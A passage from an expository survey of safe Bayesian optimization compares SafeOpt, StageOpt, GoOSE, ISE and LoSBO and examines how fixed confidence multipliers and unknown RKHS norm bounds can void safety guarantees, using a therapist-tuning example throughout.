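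How often this happens depends on whether performance and safety are the same quantity. Bottero and colleagues (2024) took max-value entropy search, another standard rule, which picks the trial that reveals most about the highest value of $f$, and restricted it to the safe set. Over 100 trials on each of 50 random problems, the restricted rule did about as well as SafeOpt when one function served as both performance and safety, but very badly when the two functions were independent. They explain that with a single function, the edge of the safe set is often a promising place to look for the best value, so the rule expands the set even though it isn't designed to. A therapist who measures pain separately from muscle response can't rely on the rule to expand the set this way.

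### SafeOpt line by line

SafeOpt is explicitly designed to expand the set of decisions known to be safe. Its inputs are the full set of decisions, a Gaussian process prior, a Lipschitz constant, the seed set and the safety threshold. Each round has six steps.

1. Compute the model's current interval for every decision, $Q_{t-1}(x) = [\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \beta\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)]$, and keep only the part that overlaps with the previous interval: $C_t(x) = C_{t-1}(x) \cap Q_{t-1}(x)$. The ends of $C_t(x)$ are the bounds $\ell_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$, and its width is $w_t(x) = u_t(x) - \ell_t(x)$. Intervals can shrink but never widen.
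2. Update the safe set $S_t$ with the Lipschitz certificate.
3. Find the expanders. For each safe decision, count the uncertified decisions that it would certify if its true value were as high as its upper bound:

$$e_t(x) = \big|\{x' \in D \setminus S_t : u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\}\big|, \qquad G_t = \{x \in S_t : e_t(x) > 0\}.$$

4. Find the potential maximizers, whose upper bounds are at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set:

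$$M_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} \ell_t(x')\}.$$

5. Choose the most uncertain decision that is an expander or a potential maximizer:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in G_t \cup M_t} w_t(x).$$

6. Run the trial and update the Gaussian process with the result.

In the table, the expanders are 0.7 and 0.8, since only their upper bounds reach the value needed to certify 0.9. The only potential maximizer is 0.4, because its lower bound of 1.6 is higher than every other setting's upper bound. Of these three settings, 0.8 has the widest interval, so SafeOpt tries it. Setting 0 has an even wider interval, but SafeOpt skips it because it cannot be the best setting and a trial there cannot certify any new setting. Once trials at 0.8 have raised its lower bound to 0.4, the therapist can move on to 0.9 and then towards the peak.

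The count $e_t(x)$ matters only for whether it is above zero, so an expander that might certify a hundred decisions has no priority over one that might certify just one.

The expanders and potential maximizers can only become fewer while the safe set stays the same, but both groups may grow again when it grows. On the original dial, where the true value at 0.8 is 0.35, repeated trials would eventually bring the upper bound there below 0.4. Setting 0.8 would then stop being an expander, and SafeOpt would use its remaining trials on the potential maximizers.

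With separate safety functions, the width in step 5 becomes the largest width among the performance function and all the safety functions. This is still the usual rule in new work. Tokmak and colleagues kept it in their 2025 scenario-programming algorithm, and Castell Blasco and Bouton use it to tune antennas.

Researchers have changed the definition of an expander more than the rest of the algorithm. Berkenkamp and colleagues use no Lipschitz constant. They add an imaginary reading at $x$, equal to the upper bound there, and count $x$ as an expander if the safe set would grow. Tokmak and colleagues, in their 2026 work on function-based uncertainty, take the safe decisions nearest to some uncertified decision, excluding those that are already potential maximizers. On the dial that would be 0.8 alone. This rule is easy to compute, but a decision at the edge counts as an expander even when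 no plausible reading there could certify anything.

### The first comparisons

Sui and colleagues ran SafeOpt and Safe-UCB on 100 random functions with 100 seeds each, for a total of 10,000 runs of 100 trials per algorithm. They measured the gap between the best reachable value and the best true value among the decisions tried so far. SafeOpt had the smaller gap on average. They attribute this to runs in which Safe-UCB neglected low-value decisions at the boundary, just above the threshold, and got stuck at a local optimum.

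This supports the argument for expanders, but the test differs from real use in two ways. The gap measures whether an algorithm has visited a good decision, not whether it could recognise that decision from noisy data. The test also used a single function for performance and safety, which is the case where a purely optimistic rule does best, judging by later experiments by Bottero and colleagues. SafeOpt's advantage would probably have been larger with a separate safety function.

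The second comparison was the film test mentioned earlier, which used MovieLens, a dataset of ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. From one group of users, Sui and colleagues learned a list of 20 numbers for each film and each user. Multiplying a film's list by a user's list item by item and adding up the products predicts that user's rating of the film. The distribution of these lists across users gave a prior for a new user, which makes the new user's ratings a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. The algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated, and each ran for 300 rounds.

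All the algorithms soon found a film with the top rating, because ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5 and many films share the highest. Sui and colleagues therefore compared how much of the reachable set each algorithm explored before its first unsafe recommendation. GP-UCB made one much sooner than the other two, and SafeOpt explored slightly more films than Safe-UCB. For the *Return of the Jedi* fan in the earlier example, both safe algorithms first recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*. Safe-UCB then recommended *Star Wars*, *Star Trek* and *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, while SafeOpt recommended *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*. Safe-UCB's choices all met the threshold too.

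When Sui and colleagues let the algorithms continue after an unsafe recommendation, GP-UCB covered nearly all of the reachable set, but the films it recommended had a lower average rating. The film test gives little evidence about whether SafeOpt finds the best film faster than Safe-UCB, and the two also had very similar average results on the rat recordings.

### StageOpt: expand first, optimize second

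SafeOpt's fifth step compares uncertainties about quantities that may be unrelated. Suppose the therapist measures grip force in newtons, with an interval 10 units wide at one setting, and comfort on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval 0.5 wide at another. SafeOpt would choose the first setting, even if uncertainty about comfort is what prevents the safe set from growing. Measuring force in kilonewtons instead would reverse the choice.

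In 2018, Sui and colleagues proposed StageOpt, which avoids comparing expanders with potential maximizers by splitting the run into two stages. The first stage ignores performance and tries the expander whose safety value is most uncertain, until every expander's interval is narrower than a chosen tolerance or a fixed number of trials has passed. The second stage uses an ordinary rule such as GP-UCB inside the safe set. Optimism is much less of a problem by then, because expansion has ended. Such a rule also has an advantage over SafeOpt's, which chooses among potential maximizers by uncertainty alone and so may pick one with a lower predicted value.

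The split also makes the trials easier to run. A clinician could ask only about comfort in the first stage, and in the second could ask which of two settings the patient prefers instead of asking for a score.

Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on 30 random combinations of performance and safety functions over a grid of 625 decisions. They ran both algorithms for 100 trials from each of 10 random seeds. They did this with one safety function and with three, and also with preferences in place of scores. StageOpt ended its first stage once the safe set had not grown for 10 trials, or after 80 trials at the latest. Its safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and it reached a good decision sooner.

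The differences were modest, however. With one safety function, the average rewards that Sui and colleagues plot from trial 40 onwards are all close to 2.1. The safety functions also varied only a tenth as much as the performance function, which is the mismatch StageOpt is meant to handle. An engineer could reduce this mismatch by rescaling the measurements, so SafeOpt may be able to match part of StageOpt's advantage.

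Stopping after ten trials without growth can end the expansion too early. On the modified dial, the therapist must know the value at 0.8 to within 0.1 before certifying 0.9. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and $\beta = 2$, that takes about 100 readings, because the margin of error after $n$ readings is roughly $2 \times 0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A therapist who stopped after ten would settle for 0.4.

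StageOpt's main drawback is that it may explore regions that have no bearing on the best decision. If a patient stops taking part during the first stage, the therapist may know a lot about which settings are safe but little about which of them work. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) raises the same concern about a more recent method, ActSafe, which explores without regard to reward and so might perform poorly while it explores. The staged design is still used, however. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the first phase samples the most uncertain expanders until the uncertainty across the safe set falls below a chosen bound.

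### GoOSE: expand only where a target requires it

SafeOpt and StageOpt both investigate the whole edge of the safe set, including parts that could not lead to a better decision. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) proposes expanding the set only when there is a reason to. Its method, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), is added to an ordinary optimization rule such as GP-UCB. The rule selects a target, and GoOSE works out whether it is safe.

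1. GoOSE computes an optimistic set, which contains every decision that repeated expansion could certify if the safety values were as high as their upper bounds. It subtracts a tolerance $\varepsilon$ at each step, so that it does not pursue differences too small to measure.
2. The ordinary rule proposes a target from the optimistic set.
3. If the target is already certified, the learner tries it.
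4. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertified decisions by their closeness to the target. It finds the highest-ranked ones that a single safe decision might certify, and tries the most uncertain safe decision that could do so.
5. GoOSE updates both sets and repeats the fourth step until it has certified the target or the target has dropped out of the optimistic set. In the second case the ordinary rule proposes a new target.

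On the modified dial, with the same prior as before and $\beta = 2$, an untried setting far from the data has an upper bound of about 2. That is higher than the upper bound of 1.7 at setting 0.4, so GP-UCB might propose 1.5. The closest setting to 1.5 that GoOSE might certify directly is 1.0, and certifying it would need a value of 0.8 at setting 0.8. The upper bound at setting 0.8 is 0.9, which is high enough, so GoOSE tries that setting, as SafeOpt does.

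Now suppose the therapist has good evidence that no setting beyond 0.8 has a value above 1.5. GP-UCB then proposes 0.4, which is already certified, so GoOSE does not test the edge of the safe set. SafeOpt would still try 0.8, because a trial there might enlarge the safe set.

Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on random functions that measured both performance and safety, 40 on a line and 10 on a two-dimensional grid. GoOSE's average regret fell faster than that of SafeOpt and StageOpt, especially in two dimensions. This is probably because a safe interval on a line has only two ends, whereas a safe region on a grid can have dozens of decisions along its edge, most of them irrelevant to the target.

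The comparison used only ten functions, and its measure somewhat favours GoOSE. Average regret counts every trial, so it penalises StageOpt for trying poor decisions at the edge of the safe set, even if StageOpt would recommend an equally good decision at the end. A second experiment, on 64 route-finding problems with maps of Mars, counted measurements instead. GoOSE needed 30 per cent as many measurements as an undirected method to find a first safe route.

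Whichever ranking it uses, GoOSE has a worst-case limit on the number of safety trials similar to SafeOpt's, but its speed in practice depends on good targets. According to *Transductive Active Learning*, GP-UCB can propose a decision that is far from the safe set and turns out to be poor, and GoOSE may then need many trials to find out whether it is safe. In that paper's experiments, GoOSE did not always need fewer trials than SafeOpt. GoOSE also leaves the therapist without a full map of the safe settings, which would matter if the aim of the treatment changed later. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) continues the approach in robotics, using optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the safe set for goal-driven exploration.

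### Information-theoretic safe exploration

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE all end by choosing the most uncertain decision from some group, but an uncertain decision is not always informative. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called ISE, which chooses the trial that gives the most information about whether some other decision is safe.

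Let $p$ be the model's probability that a decision $z$ is unsafe. The uncertainty about whether $z$ is safe, called its entropy, is

$$H(z) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

It is highest, at about 0.69, when $p$ is one half, and it approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The information that a trial at $x$ provides about $z$ is the expected fall in this entropy, averaged over the readings $y$ that the trial might produce:

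$$I(x; z) = H(z) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(z \text{ after reading } y \text{ at } x)\big].$$

ISE then considers every pair of a safe decision $x$ and any decision $z$, and picks the $x$ from the pair with the most information:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in S_t} \; \max_{z \in D} \; I(x; z).$$

The average over readings has no simple formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a close approximation whose average they can calculate exactly.

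The difference from SafeOpt is clearest when some trials are noisier than others. Suppose two safe settings each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8 with an uncertified setting that has an even chance of being unsafe. The noise variance is 0.01 at one and 0.25 at the other, perhaps because the patient moves more at that setting. By the approximate formula, a trial provides 0.23 units of information at the quieter setting and 0.06 at the noisier one. If both settings are expanders, SafeOpt ranks them equally because their intervals are equally wide.

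ISE also needs no Lipschitz constant to decide where expansion is possible. Bottero and colleagues show how much that constant can matter using the function $f(x) = e^{-x} + 0.05$, which is far above the threshold on the left and approaches it on the right. They let the Gaussian process certify decisions, so the constant affected only StageOpt's choice of expanders. When the constant was too small, StageOpt counted almost every decision as an expander and wasted trials on the left. When it was too large, StageOpt could run out of expanders as soon as the prediction came near the threshold.

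On 100 random two-dimensional functions, ISE certified at least as much of the domain within 100 trials as the best version of StageOpt. But it was about as efficient as the rule by Berkenkamp and colleagues, which adds an imaginary reading and also needs no Lipschitz constant. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, ISE and StageOpt performed about equally. So when noise is the same everywhere, much of ISE's advantage may come from avoiding a badly chosen constant rather than from measuring information. Its advantage was more distinctive in tests with uneven noise, where it found better decisions in the same number of trials.

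ISE ignores performance and has to search over pairs of decisions, which doubles the number of variables in the search. The 2024 paper by Bottero and colleagues addresses the first problem by adding the information that a trial gives about the best safe value, as measured by max-value entropy search. In each round, the combined method, ISE-BO, picks the trial that scores highest on either kind of information. Both scores are in the same unit, but Bottero and colleagues say the comparison works best when performance and safety have similar scales, so the problem that led to StageOpt partly remains.

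ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally well on 50 random problems and a simulated rotating pendulum. ISE-BO did better when the noise was uneven, and on the function mentioned earlier that barely clears the threshold along a long stretch. SafeOpt crossed that stretch efficiently only with a suitable Lipschitz constant.

### When each rule needs fewer trials

There is no common set of tests for comparing all these rules. In a September 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues say that the field lacks standard benchmark problems for control, and they have begun a collection of them called TuneControl. Nearly all the comparisons so far come from researchers proposing one of the methods compared.

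*Transductive Active Learning* makes the broadest comparison and proposes a rule that combines GoOSE's goal-directed search with ISE's use of information. The rule first forms the set $A_t$ of all decisions that might still be both safe and the best, whether or not they are certified. It then tries the safe decision whose reading would reveal the most about $f$ across $A_t$. It can therefore learn about promising decisions several steps beyond the edge of the safe set, while ignoring regions that cannot contain the best one.

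The comparison covered a one-dimensional and a two-dimensional synthetic problem, with 10 runs each, and the tuning of a drone's controller, with 25 runs. The new rule matched or beat the best competitor on all three. SafeOpt was much slower on the one-dimensional problem and the drone task, even when it had the true Lipschitz constants. ISE did poorly on the two-dimensional problem because it ignores performance. GoOSE's way of choosing trials for expansion failed on the one-dimensional problem and the drone task. These results show weaknesses of each rule but do not rank the rules fairly, because the paper presents the two synthetic problems as demonstrations of the existing methods' shortcomings.

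The same experiments show that focusing too much on the likely optimum can slow the search. A second version of the new rule gave more weight to decisions that were more likely to be the best. It was faster on the two-dimensional problem, where expansion was easy, but slower on problems where expansion was difficult. Difficult expansion can require many trials of decisions that look unpromising, as with setting 0.8 on the dial.

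The therapist's choice depends mainly on how much of the safe set matters. If only a small part of it could contain the best setting, a directed rule such as GoOSE should save trials, and it should save more when the irrelevant edge is longer. If the therapist wants a map of all the safe settings, perhaps because the goal of treatment may change, directed rules lose their advantage and StageOpt or ISE is the natural choice. Uneven noise is a good reason to use an information-based rule. If none of these conditions applies and the measurements are sensibly scaled, the evidence gives the therapist little reason to replace SafeOpt, since ISE-BO did no better on ordinary random problems and StageOpt's gains were small.

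## What happens when the assumptions behind the guarantee are wrong?

All these selection rules use the model's confidence bounds to determine which decisions are safe to try, so none of them is more reliable than those bounds. Engineers rarely compute the bounds from a theorem. In most of the applications that Stenger and colleagues review, they set the confidence multiplier $\beta$ to a constant such as 2 or 3, and Fiedler and colleagues cite one implementation that uses 4.

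Doing so voids the safety theorem. The determinant formula always gives a multiplier larger than the norm bound $B$, so it could justify a multiplier of 2 only for functions with a norm below 2, and a multiplier of 4 only for those with a norm below 4. An engineer who doesn't know the norm can't tell whether the machine meets this condition.

### How often a fixed multiplier fails

Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences on synthetic functions whose true values they knew. They generated 100 functions with an RKHS norm of 10 on the interval from −2 to 2. For each function, they produced 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set, and checked whether the whole function lay within two predicted standard deviations of the predicted mean. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets for each function failed this check.

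The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, larger than the average. It would have been about 4,450 if each function had broken its bounds either always or never, so the results are fairly close to that all-or-nothing pattern. A multiplier of 2 seems to work almost every time for many functions and fail almost every time for some others, and a therapist cannot tell beforehand which kind of response a patient has.

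A broken bound does not necessarily lead to an unsafe trial, however. Fiedler and colleagues drew all the measurements from the interval between 0 and 1, a quarter of the range on which they checked the bounds. Far from the data, the bounds are −2 and 2. A function with a norm of 10 can easily exceed them there, but SafeOpt would not certify any point that far away as safe.

They therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value and gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10 per cent above the true one. The table shows the results for different multipliers. Final performance is the recommended decision's margin above the threshold, as a percentage of the best decision's margin.

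| Multiplier | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Determinant formula, norm bound 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Determinant formula, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Determinant formula, norm bound 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

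With the multiplier fixed at 2, SafeOpt made at least one unsafe trial in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function. Fiedler and colleagues highlight this result in their text, but the typical rate was about seven times lower.

Real-β-SafeOpt is SafeOpt with the determinant formula. Given the correct norm, it had no unsafe runs in a million, although the chosen failure probability of 0.01 would have allowed 10,000. The valid bounds are therefore very cautious, which kept almost a third of the runs from getting started.

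The guarantee is supposed to keep unsafe runs within 1 per cent for every function. With a norm bound of 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe. The average across functions was only 0.859 per cent, so an engineer who checked only the average would wrongly conclude that the guarantee held.

### Why nobody can readily supply a norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues knew the correct norm because they had built the functions themselves. For a real machine or patient, someone has to supply an upper bound on the norm before the first trial. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a numerical bound, except in trivial cases.

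Some expressions for the norm require the function's exact values at many decisions. Even with those values, a computer can generally only approximate the norm from below, whereas safety requires an upper bound. For many kernels, the norm is also a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. This helps with intuition, but before treating a patient, nobody knows how much energy the patient's response has at each frequency. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) say in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that established engineering knowledge cannot currently provide a reliable bound.

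A limit on how steep the function can be doesn't guarantee that its norm is finite either. On a continuous dial, a response with a single sharp bend can have a Lipschitz constant of 4 and still have no finite norm under the squared exponential kernel, which allows only extremely smooth functions.

Choosing a high norm bound reduces the risk of underestimating the norm, but it can stop exploration. Suppose that the earlier dial has $L = 4$, noise of at most 0.1 and $\delta = 0.01$, and that repeated readings at the seed average 1.21. To certify the neighbouring settings, the lower bound at the seed must reach 0.4. Under the determinant formula, this takes 1 reading with a norm bound of 2, 3 readings with a bound of 10, 9 with a bound of 20, and 45 with a bound of 50. Many experiments don't allow 45 trials in total. A therapist who has no idea whether the norm is nearer 2 or 200 also can't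 choose a bound that is cautious but still usable.

Tuning the multiplier by trial and error, such as starting at 2 and raising it after each violation, relies on the violations the method is supposed to prevent. Fiedler and colleagues stress that a hard safety requirement applies from the first trial, so it leaves no room for a tuning phase. That a multiplier worked for one patient is also weak evidence that it will work for the next, because the failure rate varied so much between functions.

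### Wrong kernel settings

Even a correct norm bound is valid only for a particular kernel and length scale. If the length scale is too long, the model overestimates how similar distant decisions are. After a good reading, the algorithm then certifies more decisions as safe than the reading justifies, as the earlier comparison of length scales showed.

The mistake also invalidates the norm bound. The kernel that Stenger and colleagues found most often in safe applications was the Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2. With this kernel, a function of one variable that has a norm of 10 under the correct length scale can have a norm of up to 80 under a length scale four times as long. With the squared exponential kernel, the function may not have a finite norm under the longer length scale.

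Fiedler and colleagues tested this case with Matérn kernels by giving Real-β-SafeOpt a length scale four times too long, and it again ran unsafe trials. They report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but in only 9.43 per cent (943 of 10,000) of runs on the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average. Both are far above the permitted 1 per cent.

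A length scale five times too short mainly hurt performance, because evaluating a decision then gave the model little information about its neighbours. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions generated with a Matérn kernel made almost no difference to performance when the length scale was right. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the length scale matters more than the kernel type. That seems plausible for these tests, but a kernel choice that barely affects average performance could still affect safety.

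In ordinary Bayesian optimization, engineers often re-estimate the length scale as data arrive. This is risky in safe exploration, because the early trials all lie close to the seed, where the function may be unusually flat. The theory also usually assumes a fixed kernel. Stenger and colleagues mention a 2019 application in which Wischnewski and colleagues reported safety violations caused by wrong Gaussian process settings. Many safe applications therefore use fixed settings, often with a short length scale. But Stenger and colleagues add that it isn't always clear how to choose these settings for an unknown function.

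### LoSBO: certifying without the norm

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on the norm at all. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), changes a single step of SafeOpt. It ignores the Gaussian process when certifying decisions and uses only the latest reading, the Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \{x \in D : y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge h\}.$$

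The safety proof takes one line. For any newly certified decision $x$,

$$f(x) \ge f(x_{t-1}) - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge h.$$

No probability is involved. If $L$ and $E$ are correct and the seeds are safe, every trial is safe with certainty.

On the dial, a reading of 1.21 at 0.2 with noise of at most 0.1 gives a lower bound of 1.11. Dividing that bound by 4 gives a reach of 0.28, so LoSBO certifies every setting from 0 to 0.4. The determinant formula with a norm bound of 2 gave a lower bound of only 0.63, which was enough to certify 0.1 and 0.3.

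The Gaussian process still determines which certified decision to try next, so a poor kernel or multiplier may waste trials but cannot make a trial unsafe. The engineer can therefore tune both during the run. The argument also holds if the noise limit varies between decisions, or if another known function of distance replaces the constant slope.

In Fiedler and colleagues' tests, with 20 trials per run, LoSBO made no unsafe trials. Only 0.018 per cent of its runs never got started, and its final performance was 90.9 per cent, compared with 82.45 per cent for Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm. They attribute the difference to the multiplier of 2 that LoSBO used to choose trials. This was far too optimistic for functions with a norm of 10, but here it only encouraged exploration.

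These tests suited LoSBO in several ways. Fiedler and colleagues calculated the Lipschitz constant $L$ from the true functions and then added 10 per cent. They gave both algorithms wrong kernels, which cannot affect LoSBO's safety, but they never gave LoSBO a wrong $L$. The noise was also tiny, at most 0.01 in either direction.

LoSBO's method of certifying decisions works less well with larger noise because it never averages readings. If a reading on the dial could be wrong by 0.9, the reading of 1.21 would give a lower bound of 0.31, too low to certify a neighbour. Repeating the trial would help only if one of the new readings happened to be high enough. Many kinds of noise, including normal noise, have no hard limit, so the engineer has to choose an $E$ that the noise almost never exceeds, and the guarantee no longer holds with certainty.

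Noise can also push the reading of a safe decision below $h$ when its true value is close to that threshold, and an operator may then stop the machine although nothing unsafe has happened. Setting $E$ to twice the true noise limit, as Fiedler and colleagues did in their tests, prevents these false alarms. However, LoSBO can then no longer certify decisions whose true value is very close to the threshold.

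The larger worry is that $L$ is wrong. On the dial, a therapist who believed that $L$ was 3 instead of 4 could certify 0.9 from 0.8 even if the response at 0.9 was below the threshold. Estimating $L$ from trials doesn't solve the problem, because those trials already have to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and Stenger and colleagues also suggest a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the outcome depends on each setting.

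Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are usually unknown too. They are right, but I think LoSBO still improves the situation, because engineers can at least discuss a Lipschitz constant in physical terms, which nobody can do with an RKHS norm. For example, one engineer can ask how much a reactor's temperature could change if a valve opened by another degree, and others can check the answer.

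LoSBO also gives up something that SafeOpt has. The proof that SafeOpt eventually explores everything reachable does not carry over, since it depends on the Gaussian process controlling the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that there are unusual functions on which LoSBO fails to explore properly, although they did not meet one. (Their variant for problems with more dimensions, LoS-GP-UCB, certifies decisions in the same way.)

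### Estimating the norm from data

If nobody knows the norm beforehand, the trials can show that it is at least a certain size, but they can't rule out a larger one. In the first example of a Gaussian process, the single reading was consistent with both a function of norm about 1 and one of norm 6.3 that drops sharply at the close neighbour. A narrow dip between the tried decisions does not affect the readings. Any upper limit estimated from data therefore depends on an assumption about which functions are likely.

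PACSBO, short for "probably approximately correct safe Bayesian optimization", was an early attempt to build such an estimate into SafeOpt. It proceeds as follows:

1. A small neural network, trained on invented functions with known norms, estimates the norm from the current prediction and from how densely the trials cover the decisions.
2. A computer generates many random functions that fit the readings, allowing for noise, and calculates their norms.
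3. The algorithm accepts the estimate if it exceeds the average of these norms by a margin that allows for the limited number of random functions.
4. If the estimate is too small, the algorithm generates more random functions. If that doesn't help, it multiplies the estimate by a safety factor.

In three examples with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable estimate of the norm was 5.71 after 5 trials, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The method is therefore most cautious at the start and becomes less so as it collects data. In another test, SafeOpt made an unsafe trial with a norm bound that was five times too small. PACSBO also started with an overly optimistic assumption, but it corrected the assumption and stayed safe.

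The guarantee for the estimate requires the true norm to be no larger than the random generator's long-run average norm. The user chooses the generator's settings, so this is still a guess about the norm, though a less direct one. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann acknowledge that the assumption can fail when the true norm is very large, the trials are few and the generator produces functions whose norms are too small, which is when a therapist most needs protection. Their theorem also covers only the estimate, and they left proving the safety of the whole run to later work.

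Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, supply such a proof. They no longer compare the estimate with an average. With their settings, the norm bound must be at least as large as the norms of about 92 per cent of 1,000 random functions. Apart from a 1 per cent chance that the random functions are unrepresentative, the whole run is then safe with probability at least

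$$(1-\gamma)(1-\delta) = 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891,$$

where $\gamma$ is the permitted chance of underestimating the norm. This allows about 11 per cent of runs to include an unsafe trial, although the true rate may well be lower.

In a test on 200 synthetic functions, the method underestimated the norm twice, well within the permitted 10 per cent. But the test functions, like the random ones, were sums of kernels with randomly chosen centres and coefficients. The result shows that the method works when the random functions resemble the true one, but gives little evidence of how it performs otherwise.

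Six simulated control tasks provide more independent evidence. For each task, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues trained a controller in simulation and then changed the environment, for example by adding wind to a lunar landing. Their algorithm improved the controller on every task without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when its norm bound was small, sometimes by crashing the lander. When the bound was large, it mostly explored too little or stopped early.

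Part of the improvement comes from estimating separate norms for small regions around the trials. If a system multiplies its error by 0.9999 at each step, the error shrinks toward zero, but if it multiplies it by 1.0001, the error grows exponentially. Near the limit of stability, a tiny change in the controller can therefore change the outcome greatly, so the norm over the whole range is very large. A learner that stays well inside the safe region doesn't need such a large bound there.

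The theorem assumes that the true norm and the norms of the random functions come from the same probability distribution. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues concede that this assumption essentially makes their setting Bayesian, because it treats the unknown function as a random draw. The guarantee therefore has the same weakness as a Bayesian credible interval, whose failures may all occur in the same few unusual patients.

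### Modelling whole functions and learning from earlier tasks

If the computer is already generating random functions, it can take the lower bounds directly from them, without using the norm. The function-based method that Tokmak and colleagues proposed in 2026 does this by using the smallest value of the random functions at each decision as the lower bound. The user chooses a set of basic shapes and a probability distribution for how much of each shape the function contains.

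In an example with 1,000 decisions, the standard theory required 21,338 random functions to keep the chance of a broken bound below 10 per cent. Only a few of these functions determined the bounds, and a refined theory that accounts for this required 674. Using fewer functions also made the bounds tighter over most of the range, since a smaller collection is less likely to contain extreme values.

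This method assumes that the random functions and the true function have the same distribution even after the computer has adjusted the random functions to fit the readings. Tokmak and colleagues point out that their adjustment does not in general give the distribution that probability theory prescribes. A correct description of the function before any trials is therefore not enough to justify the bounds afterwards.

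The guarantee also applies to each trial separately, not to the whole run. Tokmak and colleagues tuned a real pendulum for 20 trials without a violation, which is encouraging, but 20 trials are too few to establish a low failure rate.

Data from earlier tasks could make these assumptions less arbitrary. In meta-learning, a computer uses records of similar problems to learn a suitable model for the new one. For instance, a therapist could fit the kernel to previous patients' responses instead of guessing the length scale. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, describe an earlier method of this kind for safe Bayesian optimization and note that it has no formal safety guarantee.

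A prior learned from previous patients is better grounded than a default setting, but it depends on the new patient resembling them. Even if they all come from the same population, rare responses may be missing from the records. With 100 previous patients, there is a 37 per cent chance that none belongs to the most unusual 1 per cent of the population. In the engine test by Li and colleagues, a fixed prior learned from a single old task also failed badly.

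### Correcting the multiplier after each violation

Zhang and colleagues assume nothing about the shape of the safety function. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, uses online conformal prediction to adjust the multiplier after each trial, which widens or narrows the intervals. In return, the user has to accept that some fraction $\alpha$ of the trials may be unsafe.

In the version for noise-free safety readings, the algorithm keeps a running score $v_t$. Let $e_t$ be 1 if trial $t$ was unsafe and 0 otherwise. After each trial,

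$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha'),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment and $\alpha'$ is a target slightly below $\alpha$. An unsafe trial raises the score and a safe one lowers it a little. The multiplier is 0 when the score is 0 or below, grows with the score, and becomes infinite when the score reaches 1. With an infinite multiplier, only the seeds remain in the safe set. Since they are safe, the score must then fall, and this limits the number of violations whatever the safety function looks like.

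Suppose a run has 100 trials, of which at most 10 may be unsafe, with $\eta = 1$ and a starting score of 0. The target $\alpha'$ is then 0.081. If the first trial is unsafe, the score rises to 0.92 and the multiplier to about 1.75. If the second is unsafe too, the score reaches 1.84, and the learner must return to the seeds for 11 trials before exploring again.

Now suppose the first 50 trials are safe. The score falls to about −4, and the multiplier would still be 0 even after four unsafe trials in a row. The algorithm would keep certifying any decision whose predicted value meets the threshold, however uncertain the prediction. Like the savings account in conservative bandits, this limits the overall rate of unsafe trials but offers little protection against a series of injuries late in the treatment.

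The method cannot target zero violations, because the score can fall after a safe trial only if the limit allows at least one unsafe trial in the run. The algorithm also needs prompt feedback on each violation. If an injury becomes apparent only a week later, the score will have been falling in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues' second version, for noisy safety readings, is more cautious and keeps the violation rate within $\alpha$ with a chosen probability. It needs a known limit on how likely large noise values are.

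### Does a fixed multiplier still provide useful caution?

Stenger and colleagues partly defend the common practice of using a fixed multiplier. They say that it often invalidates the theoretical guarantees but may still produce usefully "cautious" behaviour. Fiedler and colleagues also accept that a fixed value can be a useful heuristic, because engineers have reported success with it.

The figures support this defence when mistakes are easy to repair. With a multiplier of 2, about 96 per cent of the runs had no unsafe trials. Nearly all runs got started, compared with about 70 per cent under the valid bounds, and final performance was about six percentage points higher. If a violation only means picking up a small robot and restarting it, an engineer may reasonably prefer the fixed multiplier.

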